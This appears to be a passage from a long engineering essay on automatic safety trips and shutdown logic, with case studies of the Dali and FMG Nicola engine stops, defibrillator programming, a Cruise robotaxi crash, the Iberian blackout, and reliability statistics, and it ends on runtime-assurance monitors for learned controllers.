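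The crew could in theory have canceled the shutdown by pressing a button on the ship's bridge within 6 seconds of the alarm. The NTSB considers that unrealistic because the blackout set off many other alarms at the same time. The shipbuilder, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, told investigators that it intended the button for momentary false alarms and sensor errors, not for emergencies.

The trip existed because of a rule that no longer applied to the ship. The original owner had chosen to follow the rules of Germanischer Lloyd, a classification society that set technical standards for ships. Those rules required the engine to shut down when cooling-water pressure was low. A later owner moved the ship to another society, which did not require the shutdown. The shipbuilder then made it possible to cancel the shutdown but did not remove it. The engine's designer said it had never specified or encouraged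 the shutdown.

### What the shutdown cost

Without the automatic shutdown, the engine would have kept running at about slow ahead until its fuel ran out or the second blackout stopped it, providing at most 116 seconds of propulsion. The rudder would have worked for only the last 66 of those seconds, when the ship was already swinging toward the pier. NTSB concluded that the shutdown "endangered the vessel" by reducing its maneuverability, which is a weaker claim than saying the ship would otherwise have missed the bridge.

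The ship had a second transformer that could have restored low-voltage power automatically in about 10 seconds, but the crew had left its breakers in manual mode. NTSB points out that the engine would have tripped even in automatic mode, because it took only 8 seconds to trip. A longer trip delay might have let the pumps restart first. Each of these times was presumably sensible for its own piece of equipment, but together they allowed the engine to stop before power could return.

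NTSB made three recommendations about the shutdown:

- Synergy, the company that operated the Dali, should make sure that none of its ships with the same engine model shuts down automatically on low cooling-water pressure.
- Hyundai should find the other ships it built with this engine and configuration, and warn their owners.
- The US Coast Guard should study how large ships with a single engine could keep propulsion and steering in confined waters after a failure.

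The threshold formula from the second section assumes that acting on a real danger leaves a smaller loss (D) than doing nothing (M). Near a bridge, D can be larger than M. Stopping is then the worse choice even if the danger to the engine is certain, and better sensors would not help.

Suppose that running without cooling would have ruined a $20 million engine (an illustrative figure), and that hitting the bridge costs $4.3 billion. Stopping is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of hitting the bridge by less than about 1 in 200, and counting the lives lost would lower that threshold. In open water, the added chance is practically zero, so the same automatic shutdown makes sense. Whoever wrote the original rule was apparently thinking about the engine, but most of the loss in Baltimore fell on people unconnected with the ship.

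### One switch on the FMG Nicola

The next ship lost its engine to a reading that was wrong. On February 7, 2025, the FMG Nicola, a 327-meter bulk carrier with 237,000 metric tons of iron ore on board, was leaving Port Hedland in Western Australia. Its engine stopped at 8.3 knots in a channel that narrows to 162 meters. ATSB's *Propulsion failure of FMG Nicola, Port Hedland, Western Australia* (2025), an interim report from Australia's transport safety investigators, describes how the ship was meant to respond to a loss of lubricating oil. The normal pressure was about 250 kilopascals (kPa), and the response grew stronger as the pressure fell:

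- At 210 kPa, a standby pump starts.
- At 200 kPa, an alarm sounds.
- At 180 kPa, the engine slows down automatically.
- At 160 kPa, the engine trips, and the crew cannot cancel the trip.

A gradual loss of pressure would therefore have triggered a warning, started a second pump and slowed the engine before the trip. None of these earlier steps happened, because the pressure never fell. The 160 kPa trip had its own pressure switch, separate from the sensor that controlled the other three steps, and that switch was faulty. When engineers tested it later, it operated erratically, and at 185 kPa instead of 160 kPa. Since 185 kPa is still far below 250 kPa, the wrong setting alone cannot explain the trip.

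The engine had a delay of only 0.1 seconds between the switch's signal and the shutdown, so even a flicker was enough to stop it. After the incident, the manufacturer advised that a delay of up to 2 seconds was safe, and the engineers reset it to 1.9 seconds. The engine now keeps running if an erratic switch closes for half a second, but it still shuts down if the switch sticks closed.

The separate switch follows the principle that protection should not share parts with ordinary control. But because it was separate, nothing compared it with the main sensor, which was working and read 250 kPa. If the trip had needed the main sensor's agreement, a sensor stuck at 250 kPa would have blocked a genuine shutdown. Three independent switches that trigger a shutdown when any two agree would avoid both problems. The ATSB lists cheaper changes: monthly calibration, replacing the switch every two and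 a half years instead of five, and a procedure for restarting quickly after a false trip.

According to ATSB's *Erroneous switch activation led to bulk carrier engine shutdown* (2026), the crew restarted the engine after about 8 minutes. The ship drifted along the edge of the channel, but investigators found no evidence that it touched the bottom. Three tugs were with the ship when the engine stopped, although one had released its towline about a minute earlier, and four more arrived later. The Dali's tugs had left 17 minutes before its blackout, which was normal practice in Baltimore, and the tug that answered the pilot's call took 16 minutes to reach the ship.

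The tugs did much to make the stop survivable, but the engine's safety system had no information about them. A grounding would have been serious even without injuries, because Port Hedland has a single channel and, according to The Maritime Executive's *ATSB Finding of a Faulty Switch Causing Engine Shutdown Changes Operations* (2026), exports over 500 million tonnes a year, or about 1.4 million a day.

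The two investigations led to different remedies because engines tolerate the two failures differently. The NTSB wants the cooling-water trip removed from engines like the Dali's. Nobody proposed removing the oil trip from the FMG Nicola, because bearings without oil can fail almost at once and wreck the engine, which would also leave the ship without propulsion. The manufacturer allows the trip to be delayed by only 2 seconds, so it clearly does not expect the crew to decide whether to stop the engine.

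### Waiting before a shock

An implanted cardioverter-defibrillator, or ICD, monitors the heart and treats dangerously fast rhythms. It can deliver a burst of rapid pacing, which often stops the rhythm painlessly, or a painful electric shock. For years doctors set these devices to act quickly because a fast rhythm from the heart's lower chambers can kill within minutes. But the device can mistake a harmless fast rhythm, such as one from exercise, for a dangerous one and treat it unnecessarily.

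Arthur Moss and colleagues tested the quick settings in MADIT-RIT, a randomized trial published in 2012. They assigned 1,500 patients who were at risk of a life-threatening rhythm but had never had one to three ways of programming the same kinds of device, and followed the patients for an average of 1.4 years.

| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response at 170–199 beats a minute | Treats after 2.5 seconds | Only records | Treats after 60 seconds |
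| Response at 200–249 beats a minute | Treats after 1 second | Treats after 2.5 seconds | Treats after 12 seconds |
| Response at 250 or more | Treats after 1 second | Treats after 2.5 seconds | Treats after 2.5 seconds |
| Patients treated for a harmless rhythm | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Patients treated for a dangerous type of rhythm | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Patients who died | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

Both slower settings cut needless treatment by about three quarters or more, and patients did not faint significantly more often. The high-rate setting also roughly halved the death rate, avoiding one death for every 29 patients.

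The row on dangerous rhythms is surprising because the conventional devices treated more than twice as many patients for rhythms that doctors would classify as dangerous, yet more patients with those devices died. Based on this result, American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) suggests that many of the slower rhythms end by themselves. The distinction between false trips and missed dangers leaves out such cases, in which the danger is real but would pass without any action. Whether the device acts should therefore depend on the probability that the rhythm will continue, which is lower than the probability that it is dangerous.

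The effect on deaths is less certain than the effect on needless treatment. Only 71 patients died in the trial. The high-rate setting could plausibly have reduced the risk of death by 15 to 76 percent, and the reduction with the delayed setting could have been due to chance. The American College of Cardiology called the results hypothesis-generating in its summary. The trial also did not establish why fewer patients died. Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues began their follow-up analysis, *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, by noting that the cause had not been fully evaluated.

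Other studies had similar results. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions* reports that in PREPARE, an earlier, nonrandomized study, 9 percent of patients with slower settings received a shock in the first year, against 17 percent of a comparison group. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*, a review, reports that pooled analyses of three randomized trials of longer detection times found lower mortality and no increase in fainting. *Subcutaneous implantable cardioverter-defibrillators*, a long-term study of devices implanted under the skin, found that about a third of the recorded fast rhythms ended without treatment.

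### What the longer wait misses

*AHA*, Stuart's news report on MADIT-RIT, quotes an editorial by Bruce Wilkoff, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, who advised doctors to let the device wait until it was certain of the rhythm. He accepted that it would then systematically miss some important rhythms. An expert consensus in 2015 adopted much of this advice. For patients like those in MADIT-RIT, it recommended treating only rhythms that were faster than a limit set between 185 and 200 beats a minute and had lasted 6 to 12 seconds or 30 beats.

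Some patients have since been harmed by slow or missed treatment. The review of tachycardia therapies cites cases where a rhythm too slow to trigger the device continued unnoticed and led to heart failure or liver failure. Waiting can also make ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, harder to detect, because the electrical signal may shrink and the device can lose track of the beats it is counting. *A Case of VF Misclassification Corrected by VF Therapy Assurance* describes a patient whose first shock came 24 seconds after fibrillation began. The case report suggests that the slower settings may have contributed to the problem.

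Manufacturers have tried to reduce this risk while keeping the wait. *Utility of using far‐field R‐wave signals* (Okubo, Matsuzaki and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that checks a second signal, recorded between different electrodes, when the main one becomes too faint. If the main signal is missing for 2 seconds or stays weak, the device lowers the heart rate at which it will treat and switches to shocks only. It then needs only 6 fast beats to detect fibrillation, but 7 normal ones to decide that the episode has ended. When the main signal is clear, the device still waits longer before treating.

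*2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* (Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues, 2020) revised the recommended settings after reports of harm but kept the principle that trials should count for more than individual cases. The reason given is that a patient who is spared a needless shock never finds out, while doctors record in detail any case where the device failed to treat a deadly rhythm. The same problem exists well beyond medicine. Accident investigations leave out successes, as noted with the Monaca explosion, and hardly anyone writes about a trip that saves an engine in mid-ocean. Only a trial or a full count of trips would include those cases, and for ships neither seems to exist.

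### A car that should have stayed where it was

Stopping can also be the right response even when a system is designed to do something more elaborate. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her and stopped, but then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet, according to Fortune (2024). She survived with severe injuries.

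Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reports Exponent's finding that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked the pedestrian before the collision, but had then classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The software was designed to move to the outermost lane after a side impact and to make an emergency stop after other collisions. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors behind the decision to move: the software failed to locate the woman, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about where the car itself was. Koopman (2024) examined a redacted version of Exponent's technical analysis.

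Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane, where the car may cause another collision. But the software acted on its most likely explanation of the impact and gave no weight to the alternative. Suppose, for illustration, that staying in the lane does 1 unit of expected harm and moving with a person underneath does 1,000. Moving is then better only if the probability that somebody is under the car is below 0.1 percent. The software had been tracking a pedestrian directly ahead moments before the impact, so nobody could justify a probability that low without first finding out where she had gone.

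A remote employee looking through the car's cameras, or a passer-by, could have settled the question in less than a minute. Waiting would have done very little harm, because the car was in no danger that required it to move sooner and could still have pulled over safely much later.

### Generators that disconnect together

The IEC standard for process plants, discussed in the first section, warns that several units reaching their safe states at once could create a new hazard. Something like this happened to the electricity supply of Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025. According to Digital Substation, a cascade lasting about 90 seconds cut off all mainland load in both countries, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. Restoring the supply took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

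In March 2026, ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published a 49-member expert panel's final report on the blackout. The panel identified several factors rather than a single cause. These were oscillations in the grid, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power (the part of the power flow that supports voltage but does no useful work), rapid reductions in output, and generators disconnecting in Spain. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that this was the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

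A generator disconnects at high voltage because the voltage can destroy its equipment. But disconnecting can raise the grid's voltage further. The generator may have been absorbing reactive power, which holds the voltage down. Its absence also leaves the transmission lines carrying less power, and lightly loaded lines push the voltage up. This brings other generators closer to their own voltage limits.

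A simple example shows when this turns into a cascade. Suppose ten generators have protection limits at 110, 111, 112 percent of normal voltage and so on up to 119 percent, and that a disturbance takes the grid to 110. The first generator disconnects. If its loss raises the voltage by one percentage point, the second reaches its limit, and all ten are soon gone. If its loss raises the voltage by only half a point, the voltage stops at 110.5 percent and nine generators stay connected. Each generator follows the same reasonable rule in both cases. (The figures are illustrative, and real limits are closer together and less regular.)

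Lowering a limit as a precaution makes such a cascade more likely. A separate Spanish government inquiry in 2025 concluded that some plants had apparently disconnected improperly, before the voltage reached the level at which the rules allowed them to. The expert panel put more weight on the grid's inability to control the voltage, which The Citizen's *'Perfect storm' behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports as a "key" factor. The two findings are compatible, because the protection limits would not have mattered if operators had held the voltage down, and operators would have had more time if all generators had stayed connected for longer.

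Grid rules require generators to stay connected through bad conditions for a while. Under a 2016 European regulation, new large generators on the highest-voltage lines generally have to do so for at least 20 minutes when the voltage is 5 to 10 percent above normal. This protects the grid but leaves each machine less protected. Owners would probably not choose such settings without a rule, because they bear the risk of damage while everyone on the grid shares the benefit.

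### What a stopped reactor still needs

Nuclear reactors are the main example of a process that is safer when stopped. During the Iberian blackout, Spain's four operating reactors shut down automatically, and the shutdown was safe because their diesel generators started and powered the cooling.

When the earthquake of March 11, 2011, struck Japan, the three running reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down correctly within seconds. But the earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the diesel generators. A reactor that supplies 1,000 megawatts of electricity still produces roughly 200 megawatts of heat just after it shuts down, and about 15 a day later. Without enough power to keep cooling them, all three cores melted.

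Fukushima is not a reason to avoid tripping reactors, since leaving them running would have been far worse. But a tripped reactor stays safe only while its cooling works. A designer weighing the benefits of shutting down on doubt should include the small chance that the cooling fails, which is present after needless trips as well as necessary ones. If, for illustration, that chance were 1 in 100,000 per trip and a melted core cost 10,000 times as much as an ordinary false trip, the risk would add 10 percent to the expected cost of each false trip. That is too little to change the case for tripping a reactor, and the threshold would remain very low. But it gives a plant that trips needlessly many times a year a good reason to install better voting.

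### Between carrying on and stopping

Most of these systems could have done something between carrying on and stopping completely. Metrolink's trains, which slow down for weaker shaking and stop for stronger shaking, showed the advantage of this earlier. Having a milder option also means that a full stop needs stronger evidence. If the ship in the second section can only carry on or stop its engine, it should stop once the probability of danger passes about 18 percent. If it can also slow down, at a loss of 2 when there is no danger and 40 when there is, slowing down is better than carrying on above about 3 percent, and stopping is better than slowing down only above about 38 percent. A single alarm, which put the probability at 9 percent, would then justify slowing down at once while the ship waits for another reading.

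Each of the milder responses has conditions under which it fails:

| Response | Example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | FMG Nicola's engine at 180 kPa | The damage continues quickly even at low speed, as when bearings have no oil |
| Hold and wait | A generator that stays connected through high voltage; a defibrillator that waits 12 seconds | The danger grows, or the signal fades, during the wait |
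| Shed load | A grid that disconnects some customers when generation falls short | The trouble has a different cause from the one the designers planned for |
| Ask again | A defibrillator that checks a second signal; a stopped car that waits for a person to look | The second source shares a fault with the first, or nobody answers in time |
| Choose the exit state by context | A takeoff that stops below decision speed and continues above it | The system is wrong about its own situation, as Cruise's taxi was |

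When generators cannot meet demand, grid operators disconnect some customers, which is called load shedding. This normally works well, since cutting off some customers for an hour is far better than cutting off all of them for a day. Spain and Portugal's automatic load-shedding schemes both operated during the collapse but could not stop it. The voltage was already too high (see the table), and disconnecting customers tends to raise it further because it unloads the transmission lines. A partial response can therefore make things worse if the system has misjudged the kind of danger, just as stopping completely can.

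One possible remedy for the Dali is to have the engine trip on low cooling-water pressure at sea but only slow down in a channel. The crew knew they were maneuvering in confined waters, and the navigation equipment recorded the ship's position, so the information needed to choose was already available. But someone has to select the channel setting, or the engine's protection has to be connected to the navigation system. If the crew forgets the setting once in 100 departures, the engine can still trip in the channel on that departure. Connecting the navigation system adds a new way to fail to a protection system that engineers wanted to keep simple.

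The NTSB's remedy avoids this by removing the cooling-water trip, both in the channel and at sea. Engineers must then rely on the alarm, the automatic slowdown and the crew to protect the engine. At sea the crew can stop the engine themselves, and a mistake would ruin only the engine. Removing the trip is probably the better choice wherever people have minutes to act and continuing to run would at worst damage the machine. Crews cannot replace an oil trip in this way, because the bearings will fail before someone decides to stop the engine. For that trip, context matters most before the ship enters the channel, when the port can require a recently tested switch and tugs that stay attached until the ship has room to drift.

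## Can the system be relied on when its information is bad?

A port can require a switch to have been tested recently, but a passed test shows only that the switch worked that day. A machine that may overrule its operators needs stronger evidence, and how much stronger depends on how often the machine and the operators are each wrong.

Suppose a machine gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question once in 1,000 cases and its operator once in 20, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the operator is wrong about 98 times in 100, so the machine should prevail if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. But if the machine's true error rate is also one in 20, the two are equally likely to be wrong when they disagree. The case for letting the machine prevail therefore depends on someone having established its error rate.

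A low average error rate is not enough to justify letting a machine override its operator, because its mistakes cluster where its sensors are wrong, and an attentive operator is most likely to object in those same cases. MCAS, which read a single angle-of-attack vane, could have had a good record on every flight where the vane worked. Anyone who wants the machine to prevail also has to show that, when its information is bad, its error rate stays low or it gives way to the operator.

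### One fault in two sensors

Engineers usually deal with unreliable sensors by adding more of them. This works well if the sensors fail independently. Rausand's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures*, describe two pressure sensors that measure through the same small opening in a pipe. If solids plug the opening, neither sensor can measure the pressure. Both will also be wrong if a technician makes the same mistake calibrating each one. To find such weaknesses, Rausand advises looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location.

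The standard way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model. It splits a sensor's failure rate λ into an independent part and a shared part:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ.

The fraction β is the share of failures that disable every sensor in the group at once. Let q be the probability that one sensor misses a danger. If the system acts on an alarm from either of two sensors, it misses the danger only when both do, which has a probability of about

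βq + ((1 − β)q)².

The first term is the shared fault and the second is two separate faults that happen to coincide. With q at 1 in 100, a single sensor misses 10,000 dangers in a million. Adding sensors helps as follows:

| Shared fraction β | Missed per million, two sensors | Missed per million, three sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 1% | 198 | 101 |
| 6% | 688 | 601 |
| 15% | 1,572 | 1,501 |

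If the sensors fail independently, adding a second one makes the system 100 times less likely to fail. If they share 15 percent of their failures (β = 0.15), the second sensor makes the system only about 6 times less likely to fail, and a third adds almost nothing. Adding identical sensors can never improve the system by more than a factor of 1/β, which is 6.7 in this case. To improve it further, engineers have to lower β, for instance by measuring temperature as well as pressure, or buy better sensors.

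Until recently the oil industry mostly guessed at β, the fraction of failures that are shared between devices. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggest a β of 15 percent for transmitters that measure pressure, level, temperature and flow, and 12 percent for shutdown valves. The industry's handbook had assumed 6 percent for the transmitters and 5 percent for the valves. According to Rausand, the checklist in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics, can't produce a figure above 10 percent for either. Hauge and colleagues conclude that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic. They also found that β varied greatly between installations, and that some had no shared failures in certain groups of equipment, so an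 average β may be badly wrong for a particular plant.

The model is crude because it assumes that a fault disables either one sensor or all of them at the same moment. In Rausand's example, humidity will eventually ruin all the gas detectors in a room, but perhaps months apart. A technician who finds one dead detector and checks the rest can therefore prevent a common-cause failure that the model treats as inevitable.

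Voting can also make a shared fault worse. In November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze at nearly the same angle. The flight computers used the two that agreed and rejected the third, which was correct. As the aircraft climbed, the frozen reading began to indicate an approaching stall, and the computers pushed the nose down against the pilots' inputs. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. They later restored normal control by switching off some of the computers that process the air data. The redesigned MCAS, which compares two vanes and shuts itself off when they differ, would not detect two vanes frozen at the same angle.

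### Why 2,995 tests

The most direct way to establish an error rate is to test the system many times. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of demands, where a demand is an occasion on which it has to act. The probability that it gets through n independent demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An engineer who wants 95 percent confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000 needs enough tests that a system with p at 1 in 1,000 would pass them all at most 5 percent of the time:

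0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, which is 2,994.2, so the engineer needs 2,995 demands without a failure. For small p the number needed is close to 3/p, which is why it took 30,000 checks earlier to show a rate below 1 in 10,000.

If each test is a simulated ten-minute emergency, 2,995 tests take about three weeks and 30,000 take seven months, so both are feasible. These figures assume that no test fails. If one does and the engineer leaves the fault in place, the engineer needs about 4,740 tests with no more than one failure to make the claim that 2,995 failure-free tests would justify. Repairing the fault changes the system and may introduce a new fault, so strictly the count starts again.

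The tests also have to resemble real demands, which makes it hard to check how the system handles rare sensor faults. If a sensor is faulty in 1 real demand out of 1,000, a realistic set of 2,995 tests will include about three with a faulty sensor. A system that always fails when its sensor fails would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing them all, and a system that fails in half of those cases would pass more than one time in five. To support the 1-in-1,000 claim for demands with a faulty sensor, engineers have to create about 3,000 faults on purpose. Even a fault that is easy to simulate, such as a vane broken off by a bird, will be tested only if somebody thinks to include it.

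### A billion hours

For some systems, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is far too high. The usual target for an airliner's most critical systems is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. NASA's *Expected Safety Level For AAM* (2022), a set of slides on new kinds of aircraft, explains the number. When regulators wrote the rule, airliners had about one fatal accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. If each aircraft had 100 possible catastrophic failures, each one could occur at most once in a billion hours without exceeding that rate. For small single-engine aircraft, which crashed more often and had fewer such failures, the same reasoning gives one in a million hours.

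By the 3/p rule, confirming a failure rate of at most one per billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of nonstop flying for one aircraft. Scheduled US airlines flew about 192 million hours from 2010 to 2020, so at that rate the whole fleet would need about 170 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach a similar result for a computer that may fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. They calculate that a tester would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the problem in another way. They show that if software has run for t₀ hours without failing, and nobody has any other reason to trust it, the probability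 that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is only an even chance of another 1,000 without one. Testing alone cannot establish reliability over a billion hours.

One way engineers have tried to get around this is to fix faults as they appear and project the improvement forward. Littlewood and Strigini show that the improvement slows because testing finds the frequent faults first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the software less. After 40 failures in one command-and-control system, testing had taken 22 times as long as the average time between failures it had achieved. After 130 failures, it had taken 70 times as long. In some large programs, about a third of the faults would each have caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

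Another approach is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote, as sensors do. If three versions each failed once in a million runs and failed independently, at least two would fail together only three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more coincident errors than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this happens because some inputs are hard for every team. Testing can't rule out such coincidences. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two versions fail together a thousand times as often as independence would imply, and 100 years of testing would probably still not reveal it.

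A protection system has one advantage over a system that is always in control, which is that it has to act far less often. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has an enormous number of chances to fail in a billion hours, while a reactor trip or an emergency brake may face a real demand once in years. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a month and a tester could check each in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to see one failure of a system that meets the billion-mission target. They warn that this is optimistic because slow systems usually take longer to test. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini say that fast simulation has since made very long tests practical, but that the doubt then shifts to whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers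 are right.

### What regulators accept instead

Regulators therefore combine a modest numerical claim with other kinds of evidence. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for Britain's nuclear inspectors, gives 1 failure in 10,000 demands as the best justifiable claim for a single computer-based safety system. Unless a claim is strongly justified, inspectors should generally accept nothing better than about 3 failures in 10 demands.

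To claim anything better, an operator has to supply two sorts of evidence:

- *Production excellence.* The developers followed current standards at every stage, had a proper quality system, and tested every function. People who didn't design the system did some of that testing.
- *Independent confidence-building.* A team with no ties to the supplier checked the finished software, preferably by different methods. ONR strongly recommends statistical tests like those above, and they can count towards either sort of evidence.

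ONR also limits the consequences of a failure. If a plant has two different systems for one of its most important safety functions and one is a computer, the other should not be. This caps how reliable anyone has to prove software to be. By the beta-factor formula, if only 1 percent of each system's failures were shared, two systems at ONR's limit would fail together about 100 times as often as independent ones, so the second system has to be as different as possible.

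Littlewood and Strigini point out that aviation's one-in-a-billion target has not covered software faults, for which manufacturers follow a strict development process instead. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes how to show that an airliner's systems are safe. It covers numerical analysis, engineering judgment and the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. The FAA rewrote it partly because a law Congress passed after the 737 MAX crashes called for manufacturers to document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly.

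Researchers still dispute how much a good development process proves. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is only 92 percent. In 2011 they complained that hardly anyone collects evidence on how well the recommended practices work, such as how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Ashmore, a British defence researcher, shows in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and argues that merely following a standard in such cases may miss a chance to reduce the risk. The two objections are compatible, since ONR's limit of 1 in 10,000 is roughly where statistical testing becomes expensive.

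Experience in use, the remaining source of evidence, also has limits. Telephone switches in the Bell system were reportedly down for no more than three minutes a year until January 15, 1990, when a software fault shared by many switches disabled much of AT&T's long-distance network for hours.

One design gives more than the evidence for its separate parts would suggest. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how an arrangement of two channels can simplify the calculation. Put a complex channel next to one so simple that it may contain no faults at all. If the simple channel is perfect, the pair never fails. If it isn't, the pair fails no more often than the complex channel does. So

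P(failure) ≤ P(the simple channel has a fault) × P(the complex channel fails).

If there is a 1 percent chance that the simple channel has a fault, and the complex one fails once in 1,000 demands, the pair fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the simple channel has a fault doesn't depend on the demand, so a hard input can't raise both. But even a fault-free channel is only as good as the inputs it receives, and if both channels read the same broken sensor vane, both will be wrong.

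### When a neural network is sure of itself

All of this evidence depends on a written specification of what the system should do. A neural network that recognizes pedestrians has no such specification. It learned from examples, so engineers can't check its reasoning line by line, and they can learn from testing only how it handles inputs similar to those they tested.

Such a network can also be confidently wrong. A simple version computes a score s for "pedestrian" and converts it to a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of 0 gives 50 percent, 2 gives 88 percent and 10 gives 99.995 percent. In the most common type of network, the score is made up of straight-line pieces. Far from the training data, the last piece continues, so the score moves further from zero as the input moves further out. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that, in nearly every direction, such a network's confidence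 in its answer approaches 100 percent as the input moves away from the training data. A safety system needs the opposite, with confidence falling as inputs become less like the training data.

Engineers have two main remedies. They can train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty, although networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, just as sensors on one pipe can. Or they can add a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs. In 2025 Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argued that most of these detectors measure something other than whether an input is unfamiliar. Some look for unusual patterns inside the network, and miss strange inputs that produce ordinary patterns. Others look for low confidence, and flag familiar inputs that are difficult to classify.

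The usual benchmarks also don't show how good a detector has to be. Researchers often report how many unfamiliar inputs a detector misses when it is set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones. At that setting, a car whose camera supplies ten images a second would reject a familiar image every two seconds on average, and braking each time would make it unusable.

Conformal prediction can set an alarm threshold with a guaranteed limit on the chance of a false alarm. Suppose an engineer records a strangeness score for each of 19 successful runs and sets the alarm to go off above the highest. If the next run is of the same kind, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has a 5 percent chance of setting off a false alarm. Chen Xu and colleagues used thresholds of this kind in 2025 to detect failures by robot arms. Their detector learned only from successful runs, and it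 caught failures sooner and more accurately than earlier methods. But the guarantee covers only false alarms on familiar kinds of runs, not the share of dangerous runs the detector will catch.

Reviews from 2026 are cautious about relying on these systems. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, surveyed research on robot arms up to April 2026 and concluded that methods that intervene when a robot is uncertain are still immature. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that detecting unfamiliar input helps only if another part of the system acts on it, and that stopping may itself be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, found that researchers typically test the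 parts of real-time systems in isolation, so a model may score well for accuracy without anyone measuring whether it improves decisions.

### A simple backup for a complex controller

Engineers can prove little about a learned controller directly, so many restrict what it can do. In runtime assurance, the complex controller runs the process, and a simpler, verified system takes over just before the process reaches a state from which the simpler system could no longer keep it safe. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an early version, called Simplex, around 2000. Auto GCAS works in much the same way, with the pilot in place of the complex controller.

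Consider a driverless truck that a neural network steers, with a backup that only brakes. Ten times a second, a monitor goes through these steps:

1. It reads the truck's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle.
2. It takes the command that the network proposes.
3. It calculates the worst position and speed the truck could have at the next check if it obeys the command.
4. It checks whether the backup could still stop the truck in time from there.
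5. If so, the truck obeys the network. If not, the backup brakes.

Suppose the truck is moving at 10 meters per second, the network can accelerate it by at most 2 m/s², and the backup slows it at 5 m/s². In the next tenth of a second, the truck could travel 1.01 meters and reach 10.2 m/s, and it would then need 10.4 meters to stop. So the network may control the truck only while a stationary obstacle is more than about 11.4 meters away.

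The proof is that if the truck starts somewhere safe, and at each check the monitor allows only commands that will leave it somewhere safe at the next one, then it is always somewhere safe. This holds whatever the network does, even if it is badly trained or somebody has tampered with it. Engineers therefore have to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch between them, which may be a few hundred lines of code, rather than the network's millions of learned numbers.

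Runtime assurance therefore gives one machine authority over another, and the same structure can give a machine authority over a person. The designer doesn't have to show that the backup braking system makes better decisions than the driver, because it acts only when waiting any longer would make the collision unavoidable. This arrangement also best suits the two-channel formula above, since the braking system is simple enough to have a good chance of being free of faults.

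### When the monitor doesn't know where it is

The proof assumes that the truck is somewhere safe now, and the monitor can check that only through its sensors. Suppose the speed reading may be off by 0.5 m/s and the distance reading by 1 meter. The monitor must then allow for the worst case, in which the truck is doing 10.5 m/s and may reach 10.7. The truck then needs 12.5 meters to stop, plus 1 meter for the distance error. The backup therefore takes over at 13.5 meters instead of 11.4, and will sometimes brake unnecessarily.

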